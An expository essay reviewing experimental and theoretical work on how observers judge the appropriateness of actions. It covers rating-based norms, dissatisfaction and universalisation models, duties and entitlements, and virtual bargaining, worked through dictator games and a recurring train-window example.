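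The bully game fits this view well. Dictators in both versions could choose from the same final amounts, but they behaved differently because one set of actions looked like taking. Their experience of giving and taking elsewhere could easily produce that result, even if they had no stable preference about how to divide $10.

A defender of rational choice can answer that where a preference came from doesn't affect what it explains. Someone who learned to hate draughts as a child will still pay to avoid one today, and an economist can predict how much. The defender can also point out that 16 of the 52 dictators in the standard version broke the norm by keeping everything, which the raters had scored as the worst option. Krupka and Weber needed the wish for money as well as the ratings to explain this. Their model also implies that fewer people will comply as complying costs more. A theory of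 learned patterns can accommodate the dictators' behaviour too, since people also learn when others excuse selfishness, but it is less clear what one would have predicted from it.

A more fundamental reply is that a frown changes someone's behaviour only if they would rather not be frowned at, so at least some preferences must be in place before norms can shape the rest. Leibo and colleagues can accept this, because their claim undermines only theories that treat everything a person wants as given. The rational-choice reply mostly defends the narrower practice of treating people's preferences as fixed during a single decision.

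When the norm is clear, the two sides recommend much the same procedure for an observer, which is to look at what people in the group approve and disapprove of. They differ more when customs change. If preferences come first, new information about what passengers want should eventually change the rule about windows, whereas if sanctions come first, the rule may outlast everyone who ever benefited from it.

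### When the consensus is wrong

A shared standard can be unjust, and none of these methods would detect it. Raters in a town that segregated its trains could have earned their bonuses by rating it very inappropriate for a black passenger to sit in a white carriage, while an opponent of segregation who rated honestly would have lost the bonus. The raters' agreement would have correctly measured the norm. A model that learned from the town's newspapers might have predicted their answers, and a theory of learned sanctions would have explained them.

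Milder cases are harder to recognise. Raters gave a slightly favourable score to dictators who took the larger amount without checking how this would affect the recipient. A recipient who ended up with $1 because the dictator chose not to check might reasonably think this standard favours dictators.

The consensus can also be reasonable in general and wrong about one person. Suppose nearly everyone on the line agrees that opening the window an inch is fine, because it bothers hardly anyone. But the passenger opposite has neuralgia, and the cold air brings on an attack. If the actor had no way of knowing, the observer can still call the act appropriate by the shared standard, though it did harm. If the passenger had mentioned the neuralgia when they sat down, the raters' verdict would not apply, because they were not judging whether to open a window near someone known to have the condition.

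## Computing appropriateness from payoffs

Raters can judge only the situations described to them, and they haven't been asked about cases such as opening a window opposite a passenger with neuralgia. Some economists try to calculate what a group will find appropriate without raters, using the available options and what each is worth to the people involved. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) contrasts the two approaches. The ratings that Krupka and Weber collected can reflect anything people approve or disapprove of, whereas a calculated norm follows from the payoffs, which makes it easier to extend to new cases and easier to refute.

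### Adding up dissatisfaction

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov start from the idea that people are dissatisfied with an outcome if they could have had a better one. Suppose person *i* gets utility *u*ᵢ(*x*) from outcome *x* and *u*ᵢ(*c*) from an alternative *c*. Their dissatisfaction with *x* because of *c* is

*d*ᵢ(*x*, *c*) = max{*u*ᵢ(*c*) − *u*ᵢ(*x*), 0}.

This is the shortfall if *c* would have been better for them, and 0 otherwise. Adding up the shortfalls over all the alternatives gives the person's total dissatisfaction, and adding up those totals gives the group's:

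*D*ᵢ(*x*) = Σ *d*ᵢ(*x*, *c*) over every alternative *c*, and *D*(*x*) = Σ *D*ᵢ(*x*) over every person *i*.

The norm is the outcome with the lowest *D*(*x*). Kimbrough and Vostroknutov then rescale −*D*(*x*) so that the best outcome scores 1 and the worst scores −1.

In the dictator game, let the sum of money be 1 and let *g* be the share the dictator gives away. The dictator can choose any share, so the sum becomes an integral. A dictator who gives *g* would have been better off with every smaller gift, and those shortfalls add up to *g*²/2. The recipient would have been better off with every larger gift, and those add up to (1 − *g*)²/2. The group's dissatisfaction is therefore

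*D*(*g*) = *g*²/2 + (1 − *g*)²/2.

Its slope is *g* − (1 − *g*), which is zero at *g* = 1/2. The equal split is the norm, even though the theory assumes that each person only wants more money.

The same calculation for a $10 game in whole dollars gives a score of 1 for giving $5, 0.92 for giving $4 and 0.28 for giving $2. Krupka and Weber's raters gave these 0.87, 0.14 and −0.44. The theory gives the right norm and ranks the smaller gifts correctly, but it predicts only a small drop from $5 to $4, where the raters' approval fell steeply.

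Adding a constant to everything a person might get leaves their dissatisfaction unchanged, so the free hot drink that reversed the maximin result for the train window would make no difference here. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov also considered counting only each person's largest shortfall, but rejected this because it ranks outcomes by total utility, which would make every division of the $10 equally appropriate.

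### When the recipient needs the money more

Now suppose each unit of money is worth γ times as much to the recipient as to the dictator. The recipient's dissatisfaction becomes γ(1 − *g*)²/2, the slope becomes *g* − γ(1 − *g*), and the norm is

*g* = γ / (1 + γ).

If γ is 1, the dictator should give half. If γ is 3, perhaps because the recipient is behind with the rent, the dictator should give three quarters. An observer who doesn't know γ cannot tell whether a dictator who gave half gave the right amount or too little. The observer cannot infer γ from the recipient's choices, just as choices among gambles could not establish that the two passengers' units of comfort were equal.

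Assumptions about how people value money can change the norm even when everybody's needs are alike. In an experiment by Galeotti and colleagues, pairs had two minutes to agree by chat on one of three divisions of points, and both people got nothing if they failed. Two of the divisions gave one person 120 points and the other 40. The third gave both the same amount, which varied from 30 to 80 between rounds. If every point is worth the same, minimising dissatisfaction favours the equal division once it gives each person more than about 67 points. If utility rises with the logarithm of points, so that extra points matter less to someone who already has many, the threshold falls to about 58. Pairs tended to choose the equal division when it gave each person at least 50 points. The logarithmic assumption fits these choices better, but an observer would have had to pick one of the two assumptions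 before knowing which fitted.

### The open window

With only two outcomes, the theory always rates the one with the higher total utility as more appropriate. If the passenger opposite likes fresh air, an open window causes no dissatisfaction and a closed one causes a dissatisfaction of 3. If the passenger minds draughts, an open window causes 6 and a closed one causes 2, because the actor misses the fresh air. Opening the window therefore scores 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

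Kimbrough and Vostroknutov assume that everybody knows everybody's utilities, so their theory has no place for the probability *p* that the passenger minds draughts. An observer could extend it, in a way they do not propose, by averaging the scores:

expected score of opening = 1 × (1 − *p*) + (−1) × *p* = 1 − 2*p*.

The expected score is positive whenever *p* is below 1/2. The expected total comfort from opening the window, 3 − 7*p*, is positive only when *p* is below 3/7. At *p* = 0.45 the two rules give different answers, since the expected score is 0.1 and the expected total comfort is −0.15.

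They differ because rescaling discards the size of the stakes. The expected score would still be 1 − 2*p* if the draught lowered the passenger's payoff by 600 units instead of 6. An observer can avoid this by averaging the dissatisfaction before rescaling it. Opening the window then has an expected dissatisfaction of 6*p* and keeping it closed has 3 − *p*, so opening is better when *p* is below 3/7, the same threshold as under the expected-value rule.

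The result is stranger when the actor can also open the window an inch, which gives the actor 1.5 and the passenger either 0.5 or −2.

| | Dissatisfaction if the passenger likes air | Dissatisfaction if the passenger minds draughts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open | 0 | 10 |
| Open an inch | 1 | 2.5 |
| Closed | 5 | 3.5 |

The norm is now to open the window an inch, even if the observer is certain that the passenger minds draughts and even though keeping it closed has the higher total. Keeping it closed leaves the actor with two better alternatives to regret. If the window could not open fully, the norm would be to keep it closed. Adding an option that is very unpleasant for the passenger has therefore made a less unpleasant one appropriate, and the actor could hardly use that to justify the draught to the passenger.

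### What if everyone did the same?

Juan-Bartroli (2025), in *On Injunctive Norms*, proposes a different calculation, based on universalisation, which means judging an action by what would happen if everyone in that position did it. If π is a person's material payoff, valued as that person values money, then the appropriateness of action *x* is

*N*(*x*) = π(*x*, *x*, …, *x*),

the payoff the actor would receive if all the players chose *x*. The idea resembles Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could will as universal laws. Unlike Kant's principle, it ranks actions by degree and doesn't divide them into the permitted and the forbidden.

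In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, cooperating scores 3 and defecting scores 1, the payoffs each player gets when both make the same choice. The payoffs of 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player don't affect the scores, because they arise only when the players choose differently. Defecting is therefore less appropriate, even though it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

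People may still defect. In the model behind the theory, a person gives weight κ to the payoff if everyone acted alike and 1 − κ to the payoff they actually expect. Against a partner who cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ, so the person cooperates only if κ is above 1/2. Two people can therefore agree about what is appropriate but behave differently because one cares about it less.

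Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's theory also ranks mutual cooperation highest in this game, because total dissatisfaction is 4 if both players cooperate, 9 if one defects and 12 if both defect. The theory scores outcomes, so an observer who wanted to score one player's decision would first have to predict the other's, which isn't necessary with Juan-Bartroli's theory because it scores decisions directly.

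The dictator game needs another step, because a recipient has no gift to make and "everyone gives $2" makes no sense. Juan-Bartroli has the players choose a gift behind a veil of ignorance, before they know which role they will have. With $10 to divide and an equal chance of each role, a gift of *g* dollars scores

*N*(*g*) = ½*v*(10 − *g*) + ½*v*(*g*),

where *v* converts money into its value to the person. The theory assumes that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. If *v* is the square root, giving nothing scores 1.58 and giving $5 scores 2.24. For any *v* of this kind, moving a dollar from the richer role to the poorer one raises the score until both have $5. The equal split is therefore the most appropriate gift.

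### How much the calculation assumes

Juan-Bartroli writes that the theory gives the appropriateness of any action "without relying on beliefs, preferences, or choices". Other methods need ratings, an estimate of how much each person cares about morality or a forecast of what the other players will do, and this calculation uses none of them. A 2017 study that Juan-Bartroli cites supports leaving out the forecast, because telling raters how others had behaved did not change their ratings.

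But the assumption about *v* is an assumption about preferences. If each dollar were worth the same as the last, every gift from $0 to $10 would score 5 and the dictator game would have no norm. The theory also assumes that everyone has the same *v*, which rules out a recipient who needs the money more. If *v* is the square root and the recipient has a need of γ = 3, the most appropriate gift becomes nine tenths of the money. Minimising dissatisfaction gave three quarters for the same γ, though there every dollar was worth the same. Both calculations require the observer to know the recipient's need.

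The window makes this plainer. Somebody who might turn out to be either the actor or the passenger expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 from opening it if the passenger likes air, and ½ × 2 − ½ × 6 = −2 if not. Averaged over the observer's uncertainty, the score is 1.5 − 3.5*p*, which is half the expected total. So universalisation behind a veil gives the same verdict as the expected-value rule and needs the same *p*. (If the two scores for each type of passenger were first stretched to 1 and −1, the stakes would vanish as they did before. Juan-Bartroli leaves scores unstretched in games with two actions, because otherwise they could take no other values.)

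People also need beliefs about what an action does. *Norms and norm change* (Alger, 2025) models people who form their own moral norm by universalising and who may be wrong about the benefits. Suppose ten neighbours could each spend £5 on clearing snow from a shared path, and each contribution is worth £1 to every one of the ten. If everybody contributed, each would get £10 of benefit for £5, so a neighbour who knows the true benefit concludes that everybody should contribute. A neighbour who believes that each contribution is worth only 40p to each person expects £4 of benefit for £5 and concludes that nobody should. Both have universalised correctly, but an observer who knows the true benefit might mistake the second neighbour's false belief for selfishness.

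### The fishing hook

Levine and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, studied what they call threshold problems, in which universalisation gives a distinctive answer. In these problems, nobody suffers if a few people do something, but everybody suffers if more than a certain number do it. Their example is a fishery where a powerful new hook becomes available. One person who uses it catches more fish and harms no one, but if many people use it, the fishery collapses.

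A rule based only on this person's effect on others permits the first hook. The hook passes the Pareto test, and Kimbrough and Vostroknutov prove that their theory never ranks a Pareto improvement below the outcome it improves on. Universalisation rules out even the first hook if enough people would like one. It permits the hook if only a handful of people at the fishery are interested, because everyone can then be free to use it without harm. The verdict on one person's hook therefore depends on what other people want, even if they never act on it, so an observer who doesn't know how many others would like the hook is missing a relevant fact.

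*Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of research on moral judgement, reports that the judgements of both adults and children in these experiments fitted universalisation. Participants earned nothing for giving any particular answer, so the results reflect what they thought was right. The results are good evidence that people can reason this way, but weaker evidence that they do so when nobody has told them about a threshold. There is usually no such threshold on a train, where a thousand actors who each open one window in a separate compartment do a thousand times the good or harm of one.

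### Testing the predictions

Juan-Bartroli tested the theory on 203 people in a laboratory in Toulouse in March 2023. They rated actions in seven situations by Krupka and Weber's method, with a €7 bonus. Each situation had two variants that differed in one respect, and each person rated only one variant of each situation.

Three of the situations were games in which two players each choose between two actions. In all of them, raters preferred the action that pays more if both players choose it. They considered defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma inappropriate, although it always earns the defector more. Changing what a player gets for cooperating with a defector had no significant effect on the ratings, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that raising the payoff when both players choose the better action makes that action more appropriate. The ratings moved in that direction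 in both games that tested this, but by too little to rule out chance.

The dictator games were a harder test. In two variants, one player spent half an hour counting zeros in tables to earn the €10 that the dictator then divided. Behind the veil, people would want both roles to be equally well off once effort is included. If the work is as bad for the worker as losing €2, the dictator should give €4 after doing the work and €6 if the recipient did it. Raters agreed that a recipient who had earned the money deserved more than half, but they still rated the equal split highest when the dictator had earned it.

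The same thing happened when both players worked and the dictator produced €8 of the €10. When the dictator produced more only because of a higher rate of pay, the theory predicts an equal split, and the raters agreed. When the dictator had worked harder, the theory predicts a smaller gift, but raters again preferred equality. They did consider a gift of €2 more acceptable in this case, so they took some account of the dictator's effort.

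Two further situations involved contributions to a group. In one, four people each had €10 and could put any of it into a shared account. In the efficient variant, every euro in the account returned 30 cents to each of the four, or €1.20 in all. In the wasteful variant, it returned 20 cents each, or 80 cents in total. If everybody contributed everything, each would finish with €12 in the efficient variant and €8 in the wasteful one. According to the theory, people should therefore contribute everything in the first and nothing in the second. Raters thought larger contributions were more appropriate in both variants. So did the subset who had answered the comprehension questions correctly, so misunderstanding does not easily explain the result.

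In the other, everyone in a group got €10 if at least one person volunteered, and each volunteer paid €5. Money is wasted when everyone volunteers, so the theory's recommended probability of volunteering is about 0.59 in a group of three and 0.21 in a group of sixteen. For both group sizes, raters gave their highest score to volunteering with certainty.

The veil also fails to account for earlier ratings. It makes the two roles interchangeable, so giving away $10 should be exactly as inappropriate as keeping it, but Krupka and Weber's raters mildly approved of giving it away and strongly disapproved of keeping it.

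In most of the failures, raters gave credit for sacrifice, both when it made the group poorer and when it left the actor with less than the recipient. When asked afterwards what had mattered to their ratings, they ranked a statement about everyone acting the same way as most relevant. That is some support for the theory, but the ratings of the wasteful account suggest that people don't always reason as they say they do.

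### Adding kindness

Juan-Bartroli repairs the theory by adding the other person's payoff to the score. With a weight of τ on kindness, the score becomes

(1 − τ) × (payoff if everyone did the same) + τ × (the other person's payoff).

This explains why generous gifts score better than selfish ones that are just as unequal. Giving away $8 and giving away $2 are equivalent from behind the veil, but the recipient gets more from the first. It also explains why people approve of contributing to the wasteful account. Everybody ends up poorer if all contribute, but each euro a member contributes still gives every other member 20 cents, and a large enough weight on kindness makes that benefit outweigh the loss.

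Under the repaired theory, if τ is 0.5 and *v* is the square root, the most appropriate gift in the $10 dictator game is $8, but the average rating peaks at $5. Juan-Bartroli answers that raters differ, and that enough of them have a τ of zero to keep the average highest at the equal split. Of the 103 people who rated the game in which the dictator had a higher rate of pay, 35 fitted a τ of zero, 37 fitted a positive τ, 14 showed a mixture, and the theory could not account for the other 17.

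The weight on kindness may also depend on the actor's position. Juan-Bartroli suggests that people will value kindness more when the recipient is a charity, and not at all when a third party divides money between two others, since giving away another person's money involves no sacrifice. This is plausible and fits ratings in which larger gifts to charity always scored higher. But much of the original theory's appeal came from leaving little room for adjustment. With kindness included, the observer has to estimate each rater's τ, and in some games also what the actor expected others to do.

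### When the dictator can also take

The theories differ most clearly when the actor gains an option that nobody needs to use. In List's experiment, dictators had $5 to share. Some could also take up to $1 of the recipient's own money, and others could take up to $5.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov prove that when two people divide a fixed sum, the norm is the option in the middle of the list, with as many options on one side as on the other. If a dictator with $10 could give only $0, $1, $2, $3 or $10, the norm would be to give $2. In List's game, the new options are at the selfish end, so the middle moves towards taking. Juan-Bartroli's norm stays at the equal split, because an extra option does not change what somebody behind the veil would most want. It changes only the scores of the other options. Taking becomes the worst action, so giving nothing no longer scores −1.

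| Most appropriate gift of the $5 | Cannot take | Can take up to $1 | Can take up to $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimbrough and Vostroknutov | $2.50 | $2 | $0 |
| Juan-Bartroli | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |

The ratings support Juan-Bartroli's theory. Krupka and Weber's raters still rated the equal split most appropriate when the dictator could take $1. Dictators' behaviour is closer to the other theory. Many gave $2.50 when they could not take, and many gave exactly nothing when they could take $5. However, gifts did not cluster at $2 when dictators could take $1. Juan-Bartroli acknowledges that the basic model can't explain people who give when they cannot take but give nothing when they can. Someone with fixed preferences over outcomes would not change their choice because of an option they reject, so the model needs a modified utility function.

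A cleaner test would limit the size of the gifts. If a dictator with $10 may give only $0 to $5, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's norm is $2.50 and Juan-Bartroli's is $5. Juan-Bartroli knows of no study that has collected ratings for this case. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov point to experiments by Cox and colleagues in which average gifts were close to the middle of the permitted range. But dictators also want to keep money, so their gifts are poor evidence of what they thought appropriate.

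Neither basic theory can explain why raters judged taking more harshly than keeping in the "bully" game, since identical payoffs produce identical scores. In *Applying Adam Smith's Theory of Moral Sentiments to elicited social norms*, Serdarevic and Tjøtta (2022) use Smith's moral theory to explain why people come to recognise some acts of giving and taking as appropriate and others not. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov instead give extra weight to the dissatisfaction of someone who loses what they already own, and allow similar weights for kinship and status. They add that researchers must first estimate the weights from other evidence. Otherwise, they could choose weights to justify almost any verdict.

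### Blame, duties and entitlements

In *Decency*, Ellingsen and Mohlin (2019) assume that a society values a large total payoff and little inequality. They define an actor's blame as the amount of this social value that the actor could have produced but didn't. Decent people feel guilt in proportion to their blame and weigh that guilt against their own gain.

In the dictator game, every division has the same total, so the equal split is the only norm. Each dollar a dictator keeps beyond $5 brings the same gain and the same extra guilt, so anyone who finds the first extra dollar worth the guilt will find the last one worth it too. The theory therefore predicts that dictators will keep either $5 or $10, but many give $2 or $3.

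Ellingsen and Mohlin (2022), in *A Model of Social Duties*, replaced this theory with one that distinguishes two kinds of duty. Duties of justice forbid giving people less than they are entitled to. Duties of charity require the actor to promote the social value described above. Where no rule or property right fixes the entitlement, they calculate it as a compromise between right and might:

entitlement = *r* × (what the other person gets in the ideal outcome) + (1 − *r*) × (what they get if the actor is selfish).

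If *r* is 0.6, the recipient in a $10 dictator game is entitled to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = $3. Giving less breaches both duties, while giving between $3 and $5 breaches only charity. A moderately dutiful dictator therefore stops at $3. If the dictator can also take $10 from the recipient, the selfish outcome is worse for the recipient and the entitlement falls to 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −$1, but the ideal gift is still $5. This combines a fixed ideal, as in Juan-Bartroli's theory, with a minimum that changes with the options, so it is consistent with both the ratings and the dictators' behaviour. But the observer has to know *r*, and people may disagree about it.

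Ellingsen and Mohlin tried to measure that disagreement by asking people in the United States to rate the same games. They assumed that a negative rating meant the gift was below the recipient's entitlement. On that assumption, 18 per cent of raters thought the recipient was entitled to nothing, 26 per cent to $4 and 23 per cent to $5, with the rest mostly in between. But the raters were guessing the most common rating, so some of the spread may reflect uncertainty about other people's views. An earlier experiment, in which recipients could write to the dictator, provides more direct evidence. Of two recipients who received 20 kronor out of 120, one thanked the dictator for a generous choice and the other called the dictator a "greedy bastard".

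Effort changed the ratings here too. Keeping everything scored −0.65 in the standard game, −0.35 when the dictator had won the role in a quiz and −0.21 when the dictator had worked to produce the money. Together with the Toulouse results, this suggests that effort makes a small gift less inappropriate without making it the most appropriate choice. A theory that identifies only the most appropriate action would not capture this change in ratings.

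The model also applies outside the laboratory. When Israeli day-care centres started to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. Suppose coming late reduces the staff's payoff by 10 and coming on time reduces the parent's by 12. A parent who feels 1.25 units of guilt per unit of harm comes on time, because lateness would cause guilt of 12.5. If the parent pays the staff a fine of 4, the uncompensated harm falls to 6 and the guilt to 7.5. The fine and the guilt now total 11.5, which is less than 12, so the parent comes late. Raters judged lateness of fifteen minutes less harshly when there was a fine, at about −0.07 compared with −0.28 without one. But a $1 fine had almost the same effect as a $10 fine, which fits compensation poorly and suggests that any fine may change what people think lateness means.

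In the published version of the model, Ellingsen and Mohlin (2026) also separate duties that hold whatever the payoffs, such as asking before touching the window, from duties that depend on the payoffs, such as not opening the window on someone who minds draughts. An observer who doesn't know what the passenger wants can apply only the first kind.

Ellingsen and Mohlin's 2022 ratings, like Krupka and Weber's earlier ones, suggest that most people don't recognise a further duty to find out how a choice would affect the recipient. Dictators who took the larger amount without checking scored 0.11, while those who checked, saw the harm and gave up the extra dollar scored 0.82.

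## What the affected person would accept, and whether to ask

Someone who doesn't know what an affected person wants can use virtual bargaining, which means judging an action by what the parties would agree to if they could negotiate. This involves listing everyone the action affects, estimating what each person would gain or lose under each option, and working out which option they would all accept.

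Psychologists first used the idea to explain how people coordinate without speaking. Suppose two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, the first player gets 10 and the second gets 9. If both choose B, the first gets 1 and the second gets 11. If their choices differ, neither gets anything. Both players can see that the first would never agree to B, so both choose A.

In the compartment, both passengers gain from an open window if the one opposite likes fresh air, so they would agree to open it. If that passenger minds draughts, they would want at least 6 in compensation, but the actor gains only 2, so no deal is possible. When people can compensate one another, they can agree to exactly those changes that raise their combined benefit. But the compensation is part of the agreement, so an actor who takes the benefit without paying has not done what the two would have agreed.

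### Painting the neighbour's house

*When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge this way, using a story so unusual that nobody would have a ready answer. A rich stranger offers Hank money to do something to a neighbour's property, such as painting the front door blue or demolishing the house. Hank must either do it or send the stranger away. Each of 360 participants read about one offer, from $100 to $1 million, or about a threat to the life of Hank's son, and then judged ten kinds of damage. Another 100 people estimated the least that Hank would accept for the same damage to his own property.

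Participants were more likely to accept the damage when the stranger offered more, and less likely when an owner would demand more compensation. Neither amount would matter to someone following a strict rule against touching other people's property. About 60 per cent of participants seemed to follow such a rule, since they rejected every case they saw, but both effects remained among the other 123.

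Some of the strict participants may also have imagined a negotiation, but with a neighbour who would be outraged at any price. Levine and colleagues suggest a test of this, which they did not run, in which the experimenter tells participants that the neighbour is away and cannot be reached but would be happy with the deal. People who follow the rule for its own sake should still refuse.

The estimates of compensation varied widely, because one owner might enjoy a freshly painted mailbox while another might treasure the old one. To predict the judgements, the researchers used the amount that would satisfy nine owners in ten, though other cut-offs gave similar results. This assumes that people want to be confident the neighbour would agree. By that standard, an actor who offered no compensation could open the train window only if the probability *p* that the passenger minds draughts was at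 most 0.1, whereas the expected-value rule allows it up to 3/7.

Participants also said how much of the money Hank should give the neighbour. Many chose half. Others chose roughly what the neighbour would have demanded, or the whole sum if the damage cost more than the stranger had offered. Caring about the neighbour might lead Hank to pay compensation, but it would not explain the even splits. A wish to maximise total welfare might explain them, but not why other payments rose with the damage.

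A second study tested whether participants had combined the two motives. In it, Hank picked a stranger, Steve, from the phone book and had to decide whether to paint Steve's house for $1 million without being able to contact him. Hank had also read about Carol, whose house somebody had repainted by mistake. Of the 163 participants who passed the comprehension checks, 42 per cent said Hank should accept and pay only Steve, and another 42 per cent said he should refuse. About 10 per cent said he should pay both Steve and Carol, and nobody said he should pay only Carol. Only 2 per cent said he should give the money to charity, which would probably have done the most good.

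So Hank owes something to the person whose agreement he needs. The simpler rule that people should pay for damage they cause would also favour Steve over Carol, but it would not explain why so many participants in the first study gave the neighbour half of a sum far larger than the damage.

The last two studies varied the neighbour's character. Some participants read that the neighbour was reasonable and would probably agree to a deal that left him better off. Others read that he was unreasonable, very protective of his house, and would probably refuse such a deal. Participants chose "accept and share the money" more often for the reasonable neighbour. The difference was inconclusive among the first 145 people but very clear among the next 582. People therefore seem to consider what this particular neighbour would say, and to give some weight even to a stubborn refusal.

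Contractualism, the family of moral theories that base right and wrong on agreement, is divided about such refusals. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) explains that Scanlon counts only objections that anybody in the same position could make. A passenger whose neuralgia makes cold air painful has such an objection, but one who merely hates to see other people touch the window probably does not. This restriction means the observer doesn't have to consider every conceivable taste, but the passenger they imagine may accept something the actual passenger would refuse.

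### The largest total or the best compromise

Often there are several deals that everyone would prefer to no deal. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that rational bargainers will choose the one with the largest product of their gains. Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, give the example of ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to another. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would never agree. Nash's solution gives them five each, so they gain $5 and $10. The total is only $15, but the product is 50, the highest possible.

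Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which of these answers people prefer. Participants imagined that a health department was choosing among three proposals that would affect three equally large groups. In one scenario, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| | First group | Second group | Third group | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
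| Proposal one | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal two has the largest total and proposal three has the largest product. Other scenarios concerned waiting times, travel times or years of life. Each of the four conditions had 102 participants, and the conditions differed only in the charts shown with the numbers.

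When the total and the product favoured different proposals, 54 per cent of the answers from people who saw only numbers matched the product and 17 per cent matched the total. Among people who saw a bar chart designed to make totals visible as areas, the preference for the product was stronger, at 76 per cent to 12. People also preferred the product to a total with a penalty for inequality, and to a rule based only on the worst-off group.

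The results for people who were not shown charts are less reliable. When the same proposal had the highest total and the highest product, only 42 per cent of their answers matched it, not much above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Many of them evidently found the numbers hard to follow. The wording may have mattered too, since Moore and colleagues asked for the "best compromise", a phrase that suggests something everyone can accept. The two methods also usually select the same proposal, differing in about 17 per cent of scenarios with randomly chosen numbers.

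Multiplying has an advantage for an observer who can't compare one person's units of utility with another's. Tripling the first group's figures in the table triples all three products, so proposal three still wins. But the totals become 155, 205 and 255, so proposal three now has the highest total too, although nobody's preferences have changed.

### When a bargain is worth imagining

It takes effort to imagine a negotiation and more to hold one. Levine and colleagues therefore propose that people rely on shortcuts that usually give roughly the result a negotiation would have, a view they call resource-rational contractualism. People can simulate the discussion, or settle on something reusable, such as a rule or a weight for each person's welfare. They can use universalisation when there are too many people to bargain with individually.

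On a train, following the rule "ask before you touch the window" takes almost no thought and usually works well. But suppose a passenger has fainted in the heat and cannot answer. The rule was not made for this case, and a mistake could be serious, so it is worth considering what the passenger would say. According to this theory, people break a rule when they notice that those it protects would want them to.

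Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, recommend the same approach for AI systems and express it as a formula. The system should choose the method with the highest value of

expected product of everyone's gains − cost of using the method.

A resource-intensive method, such as simulating a negotiation or consulting the people themselves, is worth using if what it reveals about their preferences improves the outcome by more than the value of the resources it uses. Multiplying people's figures normally makes the units irrelevant, but in this formula the choice of method can depend on them, because doubling one person's figures doubles the product but not the value of the resources. The formula must also require that nobody loses, because multiplying two losses gives a positive number.

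In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues tested the prediction that people rely less on rules when more is at stake. In one story, the stranger offered Hank either $50,000 or $5 million to paint ten neighbours' front doors. Both sums were well above the compensation the neighbours would demand. Participants rated how acceptable each choice was on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating for painting the doors rose from 4.4 with the smaller sum to 5.3 with the larger, while the rating for refusing fell from 6.4 to 5.9. In another story, a doctor could treat patients in the order they arrived or begin with a sicker one. When all the patients' conditions were more serious, the average rating for treating the first in line fell from 5.6 to 4.0.

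These results fit the theory but don't establish that people changed their method. Someone who imagined a negotiation in both versions of the painting story might also prefer the larger offer, because each neighbour could receive far more. Even with the larger offer, participants considered it more acceptable to refuse than to paint. The commentary *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) also questions whether computational capacity alone determines which method people use.

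### What an imagined agreement leaves out

An observer who doesn't know which kind of passenger is sitting opposite might imagine the actor bargaining with an average one. Opening the window an inch is worth 1.5 to the actor. At *p* = 0.4, it is worth 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.5 to the average passenger. If the actor also handed over tea worth 1 to each of them, both would expect to gain 0.5, so they would agree.

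But no real passenger has the average preferences. With the tea, a passenger who likes fresh air gains 1.5, while one who minds draughts loses 1 and would refuse. Four passengers in ten would therefore reject the agreement the observer has imagined. Imagining a more detailed conversation would not help, because the passenger's answers would still depend on the observer's guess about their preferences.

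The person imagining what someone else would accept may also be the one who benefits. Levine and colleagues' study of rule-breaking gives the example of somebody who never liked his neighbour's lawn and so decides that the neighbour must want bleach on it. An observer with nothing at stake is less likely to make this mistake, but can still misjudge what the neighbour wants in good faith.

Correct guesses about what people would accept can also produce unfair terms, because someone with a good alternative can demand more. Suppose two people can share £10 if they agree, and otherwise the first gets £4 and the second gets nothing. Nash's solution gives the first person £7, since (7 − 4) × 3 = 9 is the largest possible product of their gains. The second person would accept £3 only because the alternative is nothing. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that many people think those with little or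 no bargaining power are still owed basic rights.

Even a fair and accurate guess about what someone would accept isn't consent. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin said of a hypothetical contract that "it is no contract at all". *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* applies this to virtual bargaining. If nobody has bargained, a player has no promise from the others and no clear reason to expect them to do their part. The passenger, likewise, has not given up the right to object, and the actor can't answer a complaint by saying that the passenger would have agreed.

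Imagining what someone would agree to is most useful when nobody can ask them, as with the passenger who has fainted. In the study, Hank could not contact Steve before deciding. The finding that some people accept a guess about Steve's wishes therefore doesn't show that they would accept a guess about the wishes of a passenger who is sitting a metre away and can be asked.

### The value of asking

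Suppose asking the passenger costs 0.5 in effort and awkwardness, and the passenger answers truthfully. The actor then opens the window if the passenger likes air, for a total of 3, and otherwise leaves it closed, for a total of 0. The expected total from asking is

3(1 − *p*) − 0.5 = 2.5 − 3*p*.

At *p* = 0.4 this is 1.3, more than the expected total from any option without asking.

| Probability that the passenger minds draughts | Open fully without asking | Open an inch without asking | Leave closed | Ask first |
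|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.65 | 1.88 | 0 | 2.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | −3.3 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.2 |

Asking is better than opening the window fully when *p* is above 0.125, better than leaving it closed when *p* is below about 0.83, and better than opening it an inch at any *p* below 1. An actor who is nearly certain of the answer can reasonably skip the question. If seeing the passenger choose a warm seat had raised *p* to 0.83, as in the earlier example, asking would gain almost nothing.

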